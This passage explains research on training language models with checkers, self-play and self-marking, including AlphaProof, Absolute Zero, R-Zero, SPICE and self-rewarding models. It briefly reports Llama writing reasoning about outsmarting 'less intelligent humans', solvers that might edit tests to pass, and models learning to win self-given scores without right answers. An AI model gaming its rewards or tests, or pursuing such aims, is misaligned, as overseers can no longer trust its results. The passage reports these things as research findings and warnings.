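AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion weights. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Given what remains to be proved, the network proposes next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A search program tries the proposals in Lean and concentrates on the most promising branches.

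The team needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. It used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean, translating each one many times to produce around 80 million formal statements. The translator improved through a loop like STaR's. For problems that experts had already translated, AlphaProof tried to prove that the new translation was equivalent to the experts' version. The translations it proved equivalent became training data for the translator.

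The final translation system correctly translated only 60% of a set of 50 Olympiad problems. But a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks those proofs as reliably as it does for a correct translation. By contrast, when the older model makes an error in one of Whisper's transcripts, the newer model learns to repeat it.

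During the main stage of training, a scheduling program chose statements for AlphaProof to prove or disprove. It favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof had solved on some recent attempts but not others, and it allowed AlphaProof to search more after failures. Successful proofs and disproofs went into the training data, but failed attempts did not. Proof steps written by people made up a tenth of each batch. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI processors running for a day. Translating the problems took about another 100,000.

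For very hard problems, AlphaProof can keep learning after this stage. Gemini and other software generate hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem. The team calls this test-time reinforcement learning. Unlike the majority-vote method of the same name, it uses Lean to check whether each attempt is correct.

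| Computing per problem | Past International Olympiad problems solved | University competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Olympiad figures leave out geometry, which Lean's library did not yet support well enough. Training on variants of a test question doesn't make the score suspect here, because a proof that Lean accepts is valid however AlphaProof found it. It takes 100 times as much computing, 50 TPU-days instead of 12 TPU-hours, to add about 10 percentage points on the Olympiad problems.

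Hubert and colleagues tried AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad as soon as the problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, much longer than contestants have. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem.

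Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. No AI had previously reached the level of any medal at the competition. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, which was also AlphaProof's weakest subject on past Olympiad problems. Even with training on variants, AlphaProof solved 20.3% of the past combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

AlphaProof also provides direct evidence that training can store the results of search. At the end of the main training stage, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps each. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

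### Does the training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubt that reinforcement learning normally has this effect on language models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The models had 7 to 32 billion weights, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and problems that include images.

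The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. But the original models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

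For example, suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and training raises that chance to 90% on half of them and lowers it to 0.1% on the rest.

| | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 15% | 99% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 61% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. The original model finds correct answers to more problems, but only for someone who can run 256 attempts and tell which are correct.

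Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the original model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. It also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. The researchers conclude that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning.

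By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than its original version at every number of attempts. This fits the experiment in *Phantom Gains*, where a stronger teacher helped a model with very hard problems but self-training barely helped.

In 2023, however, Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2 trained with ReST-EM did better than the original model at every value of *k* they tried, although its lead was usually largest with one attempt. Yue and colleagues used different models and a different training method, so both results can be right. The loss of coverage they found may depend on how a developer trains the model.

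Even if Yue and colleagues are right, this kind of training has not reached its limit. They compared six training algorithms and found that the trained models' accuracy with one attempt was still more than 40 points below the original model's accuracy with 256 attempts. Closing that gap alone could improve a model a great deal.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

Pass@k is good at detecting solutions that a model can produce but rarely does. An ordinary accuracy score barely distinguishes a problem the model solves 1% of the time from one it never solves, but 256 attempts usually reveal the difference. If the model can solve the problem on its first attempt after training, its earlier successes show that training did not create the ability from nothing.

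Failure is harder to interpret. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will still fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. If its chance is one in a million, it will almost certainly fail all 256 attempts, though it could solve the problem in principle. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. Whether a model counts as able to solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts, *k*, the researcher allows.

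Which solutions a model can produce also depends on the software that generates its attempts. In the main tests by Yue and colleagues, the software discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held up to 5% of the probability. As a result, some solutions could never appear, however many attempts the model made.

In mathematics, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On an easier set of school problems, 24 of the 25 that the original model solved had at least one solution with correct reasoning. On the AIME, the figure was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. Their programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very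 unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

A more basic difficulty is that becoming more reliable can itself amount to a new ability. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 60% of the time, it will complete all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, so it will almost always fail even with 256 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will solve the problem in 36% of attempts. The model could already do every step, but in practice it can now solve a problem it couldn't before.

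*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at the small tasks it can already solve, and that the model can then combine them into long solutions that the original model did not produce. On this view, the two sides of the dispute are partly describing the same process at different scales.

### Longer training and newer evidence

Some researchers think experiments such as those by Yue and colleagues ended too soon. One of the programming models in those experiments had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats a criticism from earlier work that many studies stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find new ways of reasoning. It treats the narrowing and widening of what a model can solve as two stages of one process.

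NVIDIA tested longer training in a project called ProRL. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the extra training expanded the range of problems that models could solve. But the gains shrank after thousands of training steps, and the models eventually stopped improving or got worse.

Training for longer can reveal gains that a shorter run would miss, but it doesn't guarantee them, because long runs can become unstable. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), simply extending a run caused a sharp drop in programming scores. The training included a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model. Replacing that copy with a newer one and clearing the training software's record of past updates allowed further progress.

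The choice of problems may matter as much as the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the ones that give it no reward. The paper argues that a curriculum, which orders problems so that success on easier ones prepares the model for harder ones, can enable a model to solve problems its original version could not. STaR's progress from short sums to long ones is a simple example, and AlphaProof's variants serve the same purpose.

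AlphaProof is probably the strongest evidence here that training with a checker can extend what a system solves. Giving its earlier versions more search, which is similar to allowing more attempts in pass@k, did not let them catch up with later versions. But AlphaProof had about 80 million problems and a search program to help it find proofs, while the training sets Yue and colleagues describe contained thousands of problems. Its success therefore doesn't show that ordinary training on a small set of problems would extend what a model solves.

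*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) addresses the dispute by changing what a base model does while it works on hard competition problems, instead of only counting its successes. It compares several explanations for one model's gains from reinforcement learning and traces those gains to a few decisions that the base model would not make. If that holds for other models, a base model may be able to carry out nearly every step of a solution and still fail because it doesn't choose the one or two steps that the rest depend on.

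## Can a model set its own problems?

Training with a checker needs new, harder problems as the model improves. People wrote most of the problems in the experiments described so far, but several teams have had models invent their own. This improves small models, though in the published experiments the gains last longer when something other than the model supplies the answers.

### How self-play works in board games

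In self-play, a system improves by competing against itself. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It began with the rules of chess, shogi or Go and no records of human games. Its neural network started with random weights, played against itself and trained on the results until it was stronger than any human player.

Board games suit this method because the rules determine who won, so nobody has to mark the games. The opponent is also always about as strong as the player, which keeps the difficulty right. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little about which moves were good.

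Most uses of language have no such rules and no opponent. Researchers replace the rules with a check, such as running a program, or with a weaker substitute, such as a vote among the model's own answers. They replace the opponent with a proposer, a model that invents problems. The proposer earns a reward when its problems are suitably difficult for the solver, the model that attempts them. One model can play both roles, with different instructions for each.

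### Problems that Python can mark

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes and solves problems about short computer programs. To set a problem, the model writes a program and chooses an input. Python then runs the program to get the output, so the model doesn't need to know the answer to its own problem.

For example, the model could write a program that adds up the digits of a number and choose the input 482, for which Python returns 14. The solver may then have to do one of three tasks: predict the output from the program and the input, find any input for which the program returns 14 (95 would do), or write the program itself from examples such as 482 → 14 and 73 → 10. In the third task, the solver sees half of the examples and a short description, and its program must also work on the other half.

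Software discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. The proposer's prompt includes some of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different, to keep the problems varied. The process started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

If *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

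1 − *s* when *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 when *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

A problem that the solver gets right 25% of the time earns a reward of 0.75. The formula gives the most to problems that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The limited number of attempts moderates this effect. If the solver has a 1% chance of success on a problem, all eight attempts will usually fail and the problem will earn nothing. For a true success rate *p* and eight attempts, the average reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is 0.07 when *p* is 1%, and it peaks at 0.65 when *p* is about 26%.

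Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model already specialised in programming, and raised the average of its coding and mathematics scores from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain came from mathematics, even though all the training problems were about code. The best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. But that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same starting point.

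The method helped other models less than it helped Qwen2.5 models. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-written mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 models can improve even when trained with random rewards, so some of their gains may come from abilities they already had.

Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for problems, the general version still scored 45.4, keeping about four-fifths of the full gain. Hiding earlier problems from the proposer lowered the score more, to 43.8, so variety seems to have mattered more than the proposer's reward. A later method, *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), doesn't train the proposer. A fixed model suggests revisions to problems, and the current solver's results guide which revisions to keep.

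Absolute Zero trains continuously instead of in separate rounds. On tests of reasoning about programs, the models with 7 and 14 billion weights were still improving after 200 training steps, while the model with 3 billion appeared to level off. The experiments don't show how much further the larger models could improve.

Llama also occasionally wrote alarming reasoning during this training, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A stray passage is weak evidence that the model was pursuing such an aim, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training needs oversight even if nobody has to choose the problems.

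### When the solver also supplies the answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (*R-Zero*, 2025) tried self-play without Python or any other outside checker. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. In each round, the Challenger first trains to write problems to which the current Solver gives conflicting answers over repeated attempts. It then writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times.

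The Solver's most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The team keeps only problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label, then trains the Solver to give those labels. If *p* is the share of answers that match, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2|*p* − ½|.

The reward is highest when half of the answers match. Huang and colleagues justify this with a theoretical lower bound on how much the Solver can still learn from a problem. The bound is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which also peaks at 50%. The table compares the two rewards, assuming that the most common answer is correct.

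| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero also penalizes repetition. It groups similarly worded problems, and each problem loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. If a fifth of the batch are near copies of one another, each loses 0.2. Without this penalty, the final mathematics score was 3.3 points lower.

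The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, rose by about 6.5 points over three rounds. The abstract reports a gain of 7.5 points on three tests of general reasoning, but the scores in the paper's results table rise by only 4.8. Two models derived from Llama gained 2 to 3 points in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 2.35 points higher when trained on self-set problems and then on human-written problems with answers than when trained on the human-written problems alone.

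But the labels got steadily worse. Huang and colleagues checked samples of them against answers from two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini.

| Round | Average mathematics score | Labels correct, judged by GPT-4o | Labels correct, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | not reported | 42% |

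Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the fourth round undid about 40% of the total gain. The two judges' estimates of how many labels were right differ, but both show a clear decline, partly because the problems got harder. A fixed version of the Solver got 59% of the first round's problems right and 47% of the third round's.

The reward makes this worse because it is highest for problems on which half of the Solver's answers disagree with the majority, where the majority answer is unreliable. A vague question can also split the Solver's answers without helping it learn. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to train models to use tools, criticises the reward for measuring only how uncertain the solver is. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement between several versions of the solver. This measures uncertainty more broadly,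 but the label still comes from a vote.

Bad labels don't fully explain the decline. The 4-billion-weight model was still improving in the third round, when about half of its labels were correct, while a 0.6-billion-weight model peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also underwent a form of model collapse.

Using one model to both write and solve problems made R-Zero less stable. Scores peaked after one round, and by the third only 33% of the labels were correct. The team suggests that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses a single model, but Python supplies the answers, so the model's overconfidence can't make them wrong.

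Huang told VentureBeat that falling label quality is a fundamental problem for this kind of training and described R-Zero as a proof of concept. Even if the labels stayed accurate, the method would work only for subjects with definite answers, which rules out creative writing and most conversation.

### Keeping the problems varied

A model that writes thousands of problems tends to repeat itself. In *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) address this with a method called Crescent. A "bait prompt" gets the model to produce questions, and a filter rejects those too similar to the rest. The model then answers each remaining question several times, and the majority answer becomes the label. Sun and colleagues report that training on these labeled questions improved mathematical reasoning and preserved general performance. The filter makes the questions more varied, but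 the answers still depend on the model as much as R-Zero's do.

Rejecting similarly worded problems does not ensure variety, because two differently worded problems may need the same method. In *Evolutionary Task Discovery*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead vary the skills a problem requires and its complexity. Their system, EvoTD, starts with a list of programming skills, such as searching a sorted list or finding the shortest route through a network. It writes a basic problem for each skill, then makes ten variants of each program, for example by enlarging the input or adding levels to a tree of data. It also looks for combinations of skills missing from its earlier problems.

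Each new problem must pass three checks. The program must work when run in Python, a language model must confirm that the problem needs the intended skill, and the solver must succeed in some, but not all, of several attempts. As the solver improves, the last check removes problems that have become easy and admits ones that the solver could not solve before.

EvoTD raised the average score of Qwen3-4B on five coding and mathematics tests from 39.1 to 42.3 in the first round, 44.0 in the second and 45.2 in the third. The gains shrank each round, but the score didn't fall as it did with R-Zero. A simpler method, in which a model rewrites problems to make them harder, reached 41.2.

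However, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote these problems, and the list of skills came from an existing dataset. The solver still had to find its own solutions rather than copy a teacher's worked answers. The results show that well-organised problems can help a model, but leave open whether Qwen3-4B could have written equally good ones.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The titles of *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* include the words "zero data", but the phrase doesn't count pretraining data. Qwen 3 8B, another of R-Zero's starting models, had already learned from about 36 trillion tokens. The Challenger could write competition problems from the start, presumably because it had seen many during pretraining. Its prompt also included a list of mathematical fields and an instruction to write problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

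Absolute Zero's results fit the view that self-play builds on what a model learned in pretraining. The programming version of Qwen2.5-7B began with lower mathematics scores than the general version but finished with higher ones. Larger models also gained more. Those with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of self-play can't teach a model anything beyond the rules of its environment and what it already knows. They compare the model to a person who can interact only with Python. That person could learn every detail of how Python behaves, but not the knowledge that programmers have built into real software.

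The argument concerns facts, not how well a model uses them, but it implies that self-play needs outside material to teach a model about the world. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human-written examples to R-Zero's loop, while *Dr. Zero* (2026) lets the proposer and solver use a search engine.

### Problems drawn from real documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model as proposer and solver. The proposer is given a passage from one of 20,000 web documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The solver then tries to answer the question without the passage, so the proposer has information that the solver lacks.

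One passage included the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the fact that they must appear equally large for a solar eclipse. Early in training, the model wrote a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later, it wrote a problem in which an alien moon the same size as ours orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. The task was to find the distance to the star. The Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon, so the star must be about 400 times as far away as the alien moon, or 150 million km.

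Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with earlier methods on 11 mathematics and general reasoning tests. In one comparison, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the questions and did not adapt to the solver. The OctoThinker models are derived from Llama.

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger question-writer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
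| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE ranked first every time, though its own developers ran the comparison. Results for these methods can vary between teams. When Liu and colleagues ran R-Zero's code on Qwen3-4B, the model scored 72.6% on one mathematics test, but the original paper reported 79.6%.

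Part of SPICE's lead comes from its documents. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B averaged 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Training on mathematical documents alone gave the best mathematics scores, while general documents gave the best scores on other subjects.

The proposer's reward made at least as much difference. Liu and colleagues tried several reward formulas in SPICE and kept everything else the same. Absolute Zero's formula gave an average score of 40.7, R-Zero's gave 43.6 and their own gave 44.9. Theirs also peaks at a 50% success rate, but it falls more slowly on either side, so a problem solved 25% of the time earns 0.82. One of the three options in *ANCORA* (2026), 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, has the same peak but would give that problem 0.75.

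To check that both roles were improving, the team held one fixed and tested later versions of the other. An early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer's questions got harder. On questions from an early proposer, later solvers raised the success rate from 55% to 85%.

Liu and colleagues argue that the documents keep the answers accurate, but this depends on the model reading them correctly. It could write a question that makes no sense without the passage, or take the wrong number from the passage, in which case the solver would train on a false answer, as in R-Zero. The documents probably make such errors less common, since copying an answer from a page is usually easier than working one out.

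### Planting bugs in real software

Wei and colleagues apply self-play to software engineering. Their model starts with a real project's code and the other software needed to run it. It plants a bug in one role and tries to fix it in the other.

The bug-planter must first work out how to run the project's tests, the small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. It then changes the code so that some tests fail, and removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. The solver receives the broken code and the missing tests, which specify what the repaired software must do. Its repair counts as correct only if it passes all the relevant tests.

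Software checks that each bug is valid. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail once the bug is added. The software also restores each changed file on its own to see whether at least one failing test then passes. If none does, that file had nothing to do with the bug, and the software rejects the bug.

To prevent cheating, the software restores the original test files before marking a repair, in case the solver has altered them. It also deletes the project's record of past changes, where the solver might otherwise find the correct code.

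The bug-planter's reward is −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid one that the solver always or never repairs. Otherwise it is 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is 0.55 for a bug the solver fixes 25% of the time, and negative for one it fixes more than about 56% of the time.

When Wei and colleagues simply told the model to plant bugs, it settled on trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned little from them. They got more varied bugs by telling it to delete whole sections of code or undo past improvements. They also reused the solver's failed repairs as new starting points. These repairs contain mistakes a programmer might really make, and their supply grows as training continues.

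The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have checked, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it did better than a copy trained on human-written or human-selected problem descriptions and tests from the same projects. The skill also carried over to a different format, since the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary English and the self-play training used only tests. Continuing to plant new bugs worked better than training only on bugs planted earlier.

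People still supplied the software, its tests and its history of improvements. The original code determines what counts as correct behaviour, so the model can set a hard problem without knowing how the software ought to work. The method does save people from writing a description and tests for each training problem.

### Starting from random weights

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues tried self-play without a pretrained model in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026). Two small neural networks, a generator and a learner, start with random weights. The generator writes programs in a language with eight basic instructions for changing, reading and printing bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The learner trains to predict the next byte of each program's output, just as a language model predicts the next token.

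Any pattern that a computer can produce has a program in this language, but most programs produce nothing useful. Rewarding the generator for difficulty wouldn't help, because random bytes are as difficult to predict as possible and contain nothing to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward outputs that would continue the learner's recent progress:

*r* = |⟨*g*, *P*Δ⟩|.

Here *g* is the gradient, which describes how the learner's prediction error on the output changes as its weights change. Δ is the difference between the learner's current weights and those it had halfway through the training so far, and *P* adjusts the size of the change in each weight. The angle brackets measure how closely the direction of the gradient matches that of the weight change. Patterns the learner has already mastered earn little because their gradient is near zero, and so do random bytes, because their gradient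 is unrelated to the learner's past progress.

The generator soon produced recognisable patterns. By round 512 it had written a program for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Random sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find such a program.

The team then tested the learner on web text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA. It had trained on none of these, but its predictions improved steadily as self-play used more computing power. The prediction error *L* closely followed the formula

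*L* = *E* + *AC*^(−α),

where *C* is the amount of computing and *E* is a minimum that more self-play can't reduce. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the error above that minimum. Training on randomly chosen programs gave much slower progress. Text generated from artificial grammars worked better than self-play for predicting language and code, but worse for images and sound.

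A model that hasn't learned any English can still predict some of it, because English contains general patterns. If "elephant" has already appeared on a page, a model that has learned to copy can complete the word the next time it sees "eleph". The learner could also work out a rule from examples. After seeing enough of them, it could reverse strings of characters almost perfectly, and it learned to add numbers.

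Natural data had some influence. Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring how well the models predicted web text and DNA, though the models never trained on either. They also chose the reward formula after trying several alternatives in small experiments.

The result is still very far from a useful language model. All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, compared with 8 billion for Qwen 3 8B. The formula describes how quickly the error falls, and a model can improve steadily while remaining much worse at English than one trained on English text. More importantly, a model can't learn from running programs what "Paris" means or that it is the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues accept that such facts must come from the world and don't propose their method as a replacement for natural data.

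Self-play may be more useful as preparation for ordinary pretraining. When trained further on natural data, the largest learner needed 35% fewer tokens than a randomly initialised model to finish learning from audio recordings, and 28% fewer for images. It also learned faster from text. These figures exclude the computation used for self-play, though one learner can serve as the starting point for many models. By the end of training, most of its advantage in accuracy had disappeared.

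## Can a model mark its own answers?

Most requests people make of a model have no answer key and no program that can check the results. A model can still score its own answers, and several teams have improved models' test results by training them on these scores. The gains seem to come mostly from models giving their better answers more often. If training goes on too long, the model may learn to get high scores without giving right answers.

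### The model as judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 70B both to answer requests and to judge the answers. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good responses and 1,630 examples of marking. To make the marking examples, they had a model score responses that people had already ranked, and kept only the scores that agreed with the human ranking.

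In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new requests. The model in training wrote four responses to each request and scored them out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The team paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring response more likely relative to the other. The updated model wrote and scored the responses in the next round.

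GPT-4 compared the model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo on a set of 805 requests. The model won 9.94% of the comparisons after fine-tuning on the human examples, 15.38% after one round of marking its own work and 20.44% after two. It also became slightly better at judging responses. It agreed with people about which of two responses was better 78.7% of the time before the two rounds and 81.7% after. The human-based marking examples had raised agreement more, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

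Longer responses may explain some of the higher win rate. The average response more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer responses tend to get higher ratings. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

The two self-marking rounds did not directly train the model to judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also rates its own judgements and is trained on those ratings.

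### Marking by majority vote

When questions have short, definite answers, a model can mark its own answers by majority vote, as in R-Zero. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, gave a reward of 1 to those that matched the most common answer and 0 to the rest, and trained the model with GRPO. They trained on the test questions without using the correct answers.

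Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, while one Mistral model's fell from 0.8% to zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks other than the one it had trained on, so its gains didn't come only from settling on answers to particular questions.

At the start of training, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the AIME questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that most wrong answers differ from the majority answer, even when the majority answer is also wrong, so they rightly get no reward. But the 92% figure makes the marking look better than it was, because about 87% of the model's answers were wrong, and a marker that rejected every answer would have been right nearly as often.

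It also matters which rewards are wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and out of ten attempts three give 7, one gives 12 and the other six give six different wrong answers. The vote marks six of the ten attempts correctly. But GRPO gives each 7 an advantage of +1.53 and every other answer, including 12, an advantage of −0.65, so training makes 7 more likely and 12 less likely.

Some of the gains may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in a standard set but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems and its responses to them were 73% shorter, probably because it had learned to stop rambling and state an answer.

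### Confidence as the reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used neither a judge nor a vote. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a model for being confident as it writes. If the model's vocabulary has *V* tokens, to which it gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_V at a particular step, the confidence at that step is

−(1/*V*) × the sum of log(*V* × *p*ⱼ) over all tokens.

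The reward is the average confidence over the whole response. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the confidence is 0 when each token has a probability of 50%, 0.51 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 1.61 when they are 99% and 1%. This reward depends on every step of the reasoning, while a vote uses only the final answer.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with three different rewards.

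| Reward | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | Writing programs | Predicting program output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Confidence | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, the model trained on the vote did about as well as the one trained on the answer key, and the one trained on confidence did slightly worse. The confidence-trained model did best on programming, although it had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its longer reasoning before it wrote code.

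Qwen2.5-1.5B made the largest gain, from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics, but this result is the least informative about reasoning because the model initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. The confidence reward taught it to respond coherently, and it could then use mathematics it must largely have learned already.

### Why self-marking can work

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Song and colleagues formalised this in 2024 as the generation–verification gap, which is roughly the accuracy of the answers a model marks highest minus the accuracy of all its answers. If a model is right 40% of the time and the answers it marks highest are right 55% of the time, the gap is 15 points. A model that learned to reproduce its highest-marked answers exactly would gain those 15 points.

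When a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the gap is zero and marking can't help. For example, if a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, it can't pick out the correct date from its guesses. Another round helps only if the improved model can still pick out answers that are better than its average.

In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a related explanation they called sharpening, in which training concentrates a model's probability on the responses it already rates highest. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which a response's reward is the log of the probability the model gives it, so training makes likely responses even more likely.

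Suppose a model answers a question with A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. Complete sharpening would make it always answer A. If A is right, accuracy on that question rises from 50% to 100%, but if B is right, it falls from 30% to zero. Over many questions, accuracy becomes the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was already right.

Zuo and colleagues found that trained models could exceed this limit. On every benchmark they checked, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy after training was higher than that of the original model's majority vote. This is possible because training on one question can change the answer a model gives most often to another. If a model learns to finish its calculations on easy problems, its most common answer to a harder problem may change from wrong to right.

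### A marker that makes mistakes

How much a fallible marker helps depends on how often the model is already right. Suppose a marker passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model gets 200 of 1,000 answers right, the marker passes 180 of those and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69% of the answers it keeps are right. If the model gets only 10 of 1,000 right, the marker passes 9 of those and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 8% of the answers it keeps are right.

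If we repeat the process, it also matters whether the marker's mistakes are random. In the table, we assume that each new model gives right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the answers kept from the previous model. If the mistakes are random, every wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing each time. If they are consistent, a tenth of the original wrong answers are of a kind that always passes, and the rest never pass.

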